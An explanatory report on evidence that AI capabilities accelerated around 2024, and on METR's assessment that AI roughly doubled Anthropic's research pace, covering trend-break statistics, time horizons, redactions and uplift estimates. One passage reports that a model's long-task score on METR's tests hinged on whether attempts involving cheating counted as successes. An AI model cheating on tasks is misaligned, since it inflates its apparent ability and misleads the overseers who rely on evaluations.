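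### Testing for a trend break

To check whether a trend has changed slope, a researcher can fit the record-setting scores with a straight line and with a line that bends once, then compare the fits. The bent line always fits at least as well, because its two slopes can be equal, which makes it a straight line. It has four adjustable numbers (a height, two slopes and the date of the bend), while the straight line has only a height and a slope, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility.

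Two common penalties are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC. For a fitted line, leaving out constants, they are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

- n is the number of data points.
- k is the number of adjustable numbers.
- RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line.

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. With 17 data points, the two extra parameters for a bend add 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC, so the bend has to reduce the error enough to outweigh these increases.

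Epoch AI applied this test to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new ECI record. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fit best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The bent line scored better than the straight one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). These scores imply that the bend removed about 40% of the squared error, more than enough to justify the extra parameters.

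Seventeen points is still a small sample. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line fit better than the straight one in about 80% of them, judged by BIC, the stricter of the two criteria. The 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. So there probably was a break, but its timing and size remain uncertain. The test also compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a smooth upward curve might have fit just as well.

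A tougher test is to fit each curve to the earlier AI models and measure how well it predicts the later ones. A flexible curve can fit chance variation in the earlier data that won't recur, which makes its predictions worse. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capability up to September 2024, and it slightly underestimated capability over the following year.

### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also checked how reliable such tests are by using simulated data in which they knew how capabilities had changed. In a typical simulation, capability rose steadily for years across 600 models and then began to rise twice as fast, while new benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. Each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. A program estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone and looked for a change in the rate of improvement.

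With realistic noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the realistic level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

The method was much worse at avoiding false alarms. In histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the pace doubled in 20 out of 100 histories and the method detected all 20, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

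On the real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just below the twofold threshold for an alarm. False alarms should be rarer for a break that is already two years old, though, because a steep slope is much less likely to arise by chance over two years than over a few months.

### Four measures and eight curves

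In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test on four measures of AI capability. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and four curves that bend upward smoothly.

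Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways because the choice of models could affect the result. The first version included only models that set a record, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third consisted of the best score available on each day, and the fourth of straight lines between successive records. The last two give every day the same weight, so a month with five launches counts no more than a month with one.

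It then compared how well the curves predicted later data. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024 and predicted everything after that. Each later fit added one more data point. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also dropped individual data points to see whether a different curve would then have scored best.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up since 2023, however Epoch AI prepared the data. Overall, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. They showed reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is good evidence of acceleration but not of any particular growth rate. The use of separate lines also benefited from hindsight,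 since the success of reasoning models was well known by 2026.

For WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

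In a newer fit by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. The reasoning models have stayed close to a straight line since September 2024, which suggests that the pace increased once and then held steady, at least until the summer of 2026.

Short runs of scores can still look like a change of pace. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model beat it for almost three months. By late August, the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, and an observer might have reported a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169 in early September, almost 4 points above the line, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above it and at the edge of the 90% prediction interval. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so these gaps could be off by a few points. Two high scores are too few to establish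 a second break, although Anthropic's internal data also point to one.

### The change in time horizons

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest estimate, from November 2026, is a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The pace on a logarithmic scale has therefore almost doubled, which is close to the change in the ECI.

Part of this comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models steepened the trend, so the doubling time since 2023 came out shorter on the new tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 for the new. METR corrected a statistical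 mistake in March, but this only changed the newer figure from 131 days to about 129, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The starting date also affects the trend. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3.6 minutes for a version from November 2023. A trend that begins in 2024 is steeper because it starts at the end of this lull. But catching up after a slow year doesn't explain the whole speedup. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's release, it would have been just under two hours when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is 5.3 hours, and the low end of the confidence interval is almost three hours.

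### Why the pace changed

Reasoning models are the leading explanation for the faster improvement, but when they arrived, developers did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out long chains of reasoning, and each answer used more computing power, all at nearly the same time. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes with benchmark scores alone.

The best date for the bend is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's two separate lines suggest why the bend comes earlier. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the other, and rises more steeply. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A bent line can't jump, so it can only reproduce a sudden rise in September by steepening months earlier.

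That may not be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster. By Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in less than 11 months. The early scores are uncertain by around 5 points either way, and GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that a slow year after it isn't surprising. Still, the chips that developers bought in the 2023 boom were coming into use and may have helped, and some developers may have used more reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models.

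The safety group Redwood Research has some of the best evidence on how much written reasoning contributes. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning (called "chain of thought", or CoT) before answering. They then estimated 50% time horizons using METR's method.

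Without written reasoning, models' time horizon has doubled only about every 373 days since 2019. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes without it, while models that can reason in writing and use tools handle software tasks that take people many hours. Ward and colleagues report that their trend and METR's diverge after GPT-4 and conclude that most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

The comparison is rough because the confidence interval for the 373-day doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes the 182 days that Ward and colleagues give for METR's trend. The benchmarks also differ from METR's tasks, and for some benchmarks Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how long a person would need. Models that have learned to reason in writing may also do unusually badly when they must answer immediately. As a check, Ward and colleagues measured difficulty by the amount of reasoning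 that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each problem. On that scale the doubling time was 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571.

Redwood's result is compatible with a speed-up among non-reasoning models. Epoch AI classifies models as non-reasoning by how developers trained them, and models in this group, such as GPT-4o, can still write out their working. They could have improved by making better use of those written steps, which Redwood's test didn't allow.

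If a model does better because it writes ten times as much before answering, its answers are also slower and more expensive for users. The ECI and the time horizon measure the better performance but don't account for the added time and expense.

### The problem of units

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI, raises a more basic objection. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as from 20 to 30, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain at the bottom of the ECI is the same amount of improvement as a ten-point gain at the top. The scores may rank models correctly while overstating some gaps between them and understating others, and a claim about acceleration depends on the size of those gaps.

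The size of a gain in time horizon depends heavily on the scale used. The essay gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. That sounds more plausible, but this is a weak reason to choose the logarithmic scale.

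Even so, the 2024 break needs an explanation, because the trend was straight before it. The more serious possibility is that the break comes from the tests.

Researchers published many new benchmarks from 2024 onward, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The essay estimates that these separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Tasks with many steps tend to separate models more sharply. For example, if a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points, but its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%.

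METR's collection also combines different kinds of tasks. Its easiest quarter consists mainly of very short software tasks, and most of the rest are longer. The best models' completion rate starts to rise faster at about 25%, just where the short tasks run out. If longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. The ECI and the time horizon might then both show acceleration because they share this flaw. WeirdML, the measure that didn't show acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply.

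The ECI's formula partly guards against this problem by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. If the formula is right, a sharper benchmark shouldn't make models look more capable. The essay accepts that the formula may have handled the new benchmarks correctly. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because most recent models score near the top of them. Recalculating the index with only the earlier or only the later benchmarks would be a useful check, but the essay doesn't do this because it would leave so few scores that noise could hide a real break.

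There is independent evidence that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, and the best models' horizons passed through most of that range in 2024. If this had been the main cause of the speed-up, growth should have slowed once models got past that range, but it didn't slow much. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon rose from one hour to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 113 days. This doesn't rule out the essay's explanation, since all of that growth was on METR's longer tasks.

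### Tasks with checkable answers

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. The method needs a clear signal of success, and a program can easily run code or compare a numerical answer with the correct one. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

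The ECI covers more subjects than the other two, but Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. METR has found exponential growth in time horizons outside software too, though the horizons differ greatly in length between fields. This is evidence of fast progress in those fields, but not of a change of pace in 2024. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

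A related worry is that developers train their models to do well on particular tests. To check, Ho and colleagues compared 9 recent benchmarks whose results developers publish with 10 whose results they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random groupings of benchmarks could produce a difference that large. Training for specific tests therefore seems to be a minor factor, though the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training for coding and mathematics in general.

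An acceleration limited to these fields would still matter, because software is a large industry and AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. But these measures don't show whether AI is getting better at law or teaching twice as fast as before.

### A gain that might fade

Even a real acceleration could be temporary. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, and its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the best models around that time were between an hour and a half and two hours, so the horizon should have levelled off at about three or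 four hours.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But they measured the error in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the squared error, while a 100% error on a five-minute horizon adds only 25, so the result depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested all the curves on the data they had fitted them to.

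They also offered a model with a clearer rationale. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two parts, its basic ability and the boost it gets from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both parts follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The base grows quickly and then levels off, but reasoning starts contributing early enough to keep the total rising. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten after the last one. On this account, exponential progress comes from a series of breakthroughs and continues only as long as new ones arrive.

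Ge and colleagues fitted separate base and reasoning curves to METR's data. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off while METR's kept climbing. They presented it as a plausible alternative, mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are, and asked for comparisons with later models.

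The simple S-curve has failed, because newer models have scored above the ceiling it implied. The newest model in the paper's data is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks, which is above the ceiling, though the margin of error was very wide. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours, and the low end of its confidence interval was above five hours.

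The two-part model is harder to judge because METR's tasks had become too easy by the time the model's forecast diverged. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure would fit a plateau, since it is slightly below Opus 4.6's. The higher figure would be far above the exponential forecast, but it is also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

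Later evidence counts against a plateau. Using its longer tasks, METR still found a doubling time of under four months in November. The ECI record rose by more than 11 points between June and November 2026, almost twice the increase expected from Epoch AI's trend line. Five months is a short period, though, and the limits on expanding reinforcement learning that developers predicted in early 2025 could still slow progress in 2027. A continued rise wouldn't refute the two-part model's central idea, because the model allows for new breakthroughs. Companies keep many of their training methods secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether a breakthrough has occurred.

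## Is AI speeding up the development of AI?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the increase. The doubling is plausible, but METR based its estimate largely on evidence that Anthropic won't let it publish. AI's contribution to the increase is much less certain.

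### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

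Anthropic also shared the scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR put these on the same timeline as the public models by using the day each became available to most employees. A chart of public launches leaves out the time before release when a model is already helping to build its successor. METR based this assessment on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

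Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and checkable results, so the estimate may not apply to more open-ended work.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder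 to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

METR kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The team probably wasn't biased towards finding a large speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff hadn't expected one, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. In June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model roughly on trend, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace since the previous October. But the June test was quick, and its tasks were too easy to show the limits of Mythos 5's abilities, so it's weak evidence against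 the later finding.

### What Anthropic's index shows

The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. A user of the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the new slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an old one of about 15. (AECI points and ECI points may not be the same size, so these slopes can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.)

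The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption affects how much improvement a given rise in score represents. On the logistic curve that the ECI uses, a rise from 90% to 95% on a test represents 1.84 times as much improvement as a rise from 50% to 60%. On a normal curve, which has thinner tails, it represents only 1.43 times as much. Recent models tend to score near the top of older tests, so a curve that gives more credit for the last few points makes recent progress look faster. The choice of curve matters more when benchmarks are saturated, and METR warned that Anthropic's are increasingly so.

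The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation is a reason to doubt the doubling, while the second suggests that the lower estimate partly reflects how other companies train for tests.

The published evidence therefore fits anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its narrower judgement of "around twice".

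### A lasting change or a jump at Mythos?

A single large advance can look like a faster pace. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and an unusually large training run adds another 10 points one year. That year's gain is 25 points, or 1.7 times the usual, but the next year's gain is 15 again.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, may have been such an advance. Todd suspected from its price that it was an unusually large model. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a single jump in April should have affected the estimate less as newer scores came in. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

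There may have been both a one-time jump and a faster pace afterwards. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. If so, the pace increased, but by less than METR's main figure.

The unreleased models may also add less evidence than one would expect from their number. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate, so dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the models in each pair aren't independent points on the trend.

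METR (2026) has since identified the unreleased model called "Model 3 Early" in the assessment as an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, then set a record on the public ECI. The record supports the view that progress continued after the jump, but one more high score can't show how fast.

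### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The size of the speed-up helps determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. To meet the threshold, as Cotra paraphrases it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

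METR and Anthropic had disagreed about such judgements before. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

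In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

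In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing, published the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

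These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The choice of baseline matters more. METR compared the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, and warned that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate as the baseline. If that rate was 10% above the average, a 1.9-fold speed-up becomes 1.7-fold.

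Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. In Cotra's paraphrase, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an estimate of the share of the company's research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so any errors in their ratings affect the result.

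The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much it speeds up research. If AI had taken over 26% of a fixed list of jobs and done them instantly, while people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole list would take 74% as long, making research 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI's real effect could be larger, because it also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because some of what Claude leads may be low-value work that nobody would have done otherwise.

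METR's findings suggest that people still do the most important work. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". In a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the things that determine how fast models improve. She estimates that they would need to be about ten times as fast, but each step of that estimate requires an assumption.

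She begins with effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and designs, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". On a logarithmic scale, their growth rates add together. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If training compute still contributes one, compute multipliers must contribute three to double the total to four, so they have to grow three times as fast. If compute multipliers used to contribute two units and training compute one, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast to double the total.

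Cotra's figure for this step is about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to algorithms providing half to two-thirds of past progress. Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency would give about 3.5. Cotra extends her range down to 2 because METR's speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Next she considers what it takes to find new compute multipliers. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a simple model from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

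research progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling research progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. She guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the uplift is now around ten.

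| Quantity | Speed-up needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | About 2-fold | METR's estimate is right and AI is the cause |
| Compute multipliers | 2- to 3-fold | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour at the start | 4- to 9-fold | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour now | About 10-fold | Ideas have become harder to find |

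A tenfold uplift in this sense is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one person would. Cotra compares it to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about twelvefold, which is close to her figure, but METR treated these informal polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code that staff merge, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

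A tenfold increase in researchers' productivity is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of research. If AI raised output only by taking over some of the work, it would need to take over 90% to make researchers ten times as productive. Either AI also makes people far faster at the work they lead, or the true uplift is well below tenfold. A lower uplift is more likely if Anthropic has been expanding its experiments faster than before, because the squaring in Cotra's third row would then no longer hold.

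### How much of the credit belongs to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first rose. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

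Training compute is separate from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably used much more of the latter. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test. A company that wants the most progress for its money would then buy K times as much computing power for experiments, if each extra unit costs the same. Software progress is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55% of that increase and computing power 45%.

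According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the whole acceleration to 44%. Research computing accounts for 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%.

The interviews give the argument some support. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another said they were limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. METR also foresaw no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can add more.

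The weakest assumption is that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and the market price of computing power rose sharply in early 2026. If the cost of each extra unit rises steeply, the company buys less and AI's share of the credit grows. According to Barlark, though, that share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

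AI's share could also be larger if Anthropic was slow to adjust how it divides its computing power. For the share to reach 80% that way, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be shocked by that, because he thinks AI companies constantly reconsider this division. AI's share would also be larger if labour mattered far more than compute, but Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research computing, which suggests it doesn't.

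Some of the disagreement comes from what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic expands its experiments because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, the company would have had no reason to expand them, so the whole gain would disappear. The 44% figure covers only what AI would have achieved if research computing had stayed on its old trend. METR's 80% may include the extra computing power that AI made worthwhile, in which case both figures could be right.

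The distinction still matters for policy. If faster progress depends on more experiments, a government could slow it by restricting research computing, the policy Tadepalli's result favours. The distinction also changes Cotra's estimate. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, a two- to threefold gain in research progress needs only a two- to threefold increase in labour, instead of four- to ninefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

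### Could the speed-up feed itself?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three links. More capable models do more research work, this raises the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable models. If the loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

Davidson thinks METR's findings mainly strengthen the first link, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful research labour. He changed his view of the second only a little. A roughly doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would prevent any speed-up like this, but shortages could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. *AI Is Speeding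 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

If Tadepalli is right about research computing, Davidson's inference about the second link is weaker, because a company that greatly expanded its experiments hasn't shown what AI can do with fixed computing power.

Forecasts also depend on this question. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's estimates as showing that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The 1.7 figure is 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Using Tadepalli's 44% instead gives about 1.4.

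### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's speed-up?

Another explanation doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared the trends of individual companies on the public ECI. The industry-wide break that Epoch AI found in 2024 turned out to be mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend didn't accelerate that year, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Both companies' trends looked close to straight before and after their changes in slope.

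OpenAI's break is usually attributed to reasoning models and the reinforcement learning behind them. Nobody credits coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't also come from large-scale reinforcement learning that arrived there later.

If that is right, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two speed-ups and conclude that the frontier now moves four times as fast as it did before 2024. Anthropic's earlier pace was a little higher than OpenAI's, so after its own speed-up it caught up and took the lead.

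The timing supports nostalgebraist's view of what started the acceleration. The pace rose around October 2025, and Anthropic estimates that Claude still led less than 1% of research four months later. AI was already helping people write code by then, but it's hard to see how that help alone could have doubled the pace so early.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, because it also gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept the pace high since. For METR to be right, AI's contribution must have grown as the earlier causes faded. That could have happened if reinforcement learning gave a large gain at first and a smaller one as developers scaled it up. But one cause would have had to replace another without obviously changing the trend, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation needs only one cause. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for its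 view.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its break, whereas OpenAI's break came around the time of its first reasoning model. This difference in timing somewhat weakens the comparison, unless Anthropic began using reinforcement learning on a large scale only later.

### Evidence from OpenAI

Data from a second company could show whether the cause is common to the industry. OpenAI recently published figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give each one's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower values are better. OpenAI tested every model on the same text from its own codebase.

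*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a bent line to these figures, with the bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in five months as it did in three years at the old one.

This measure covers only one stage of training, and much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning at a later stage. A sevenfold change in the measure therefore doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. The baseline was probably slow because so much of the progress came from that later stage.

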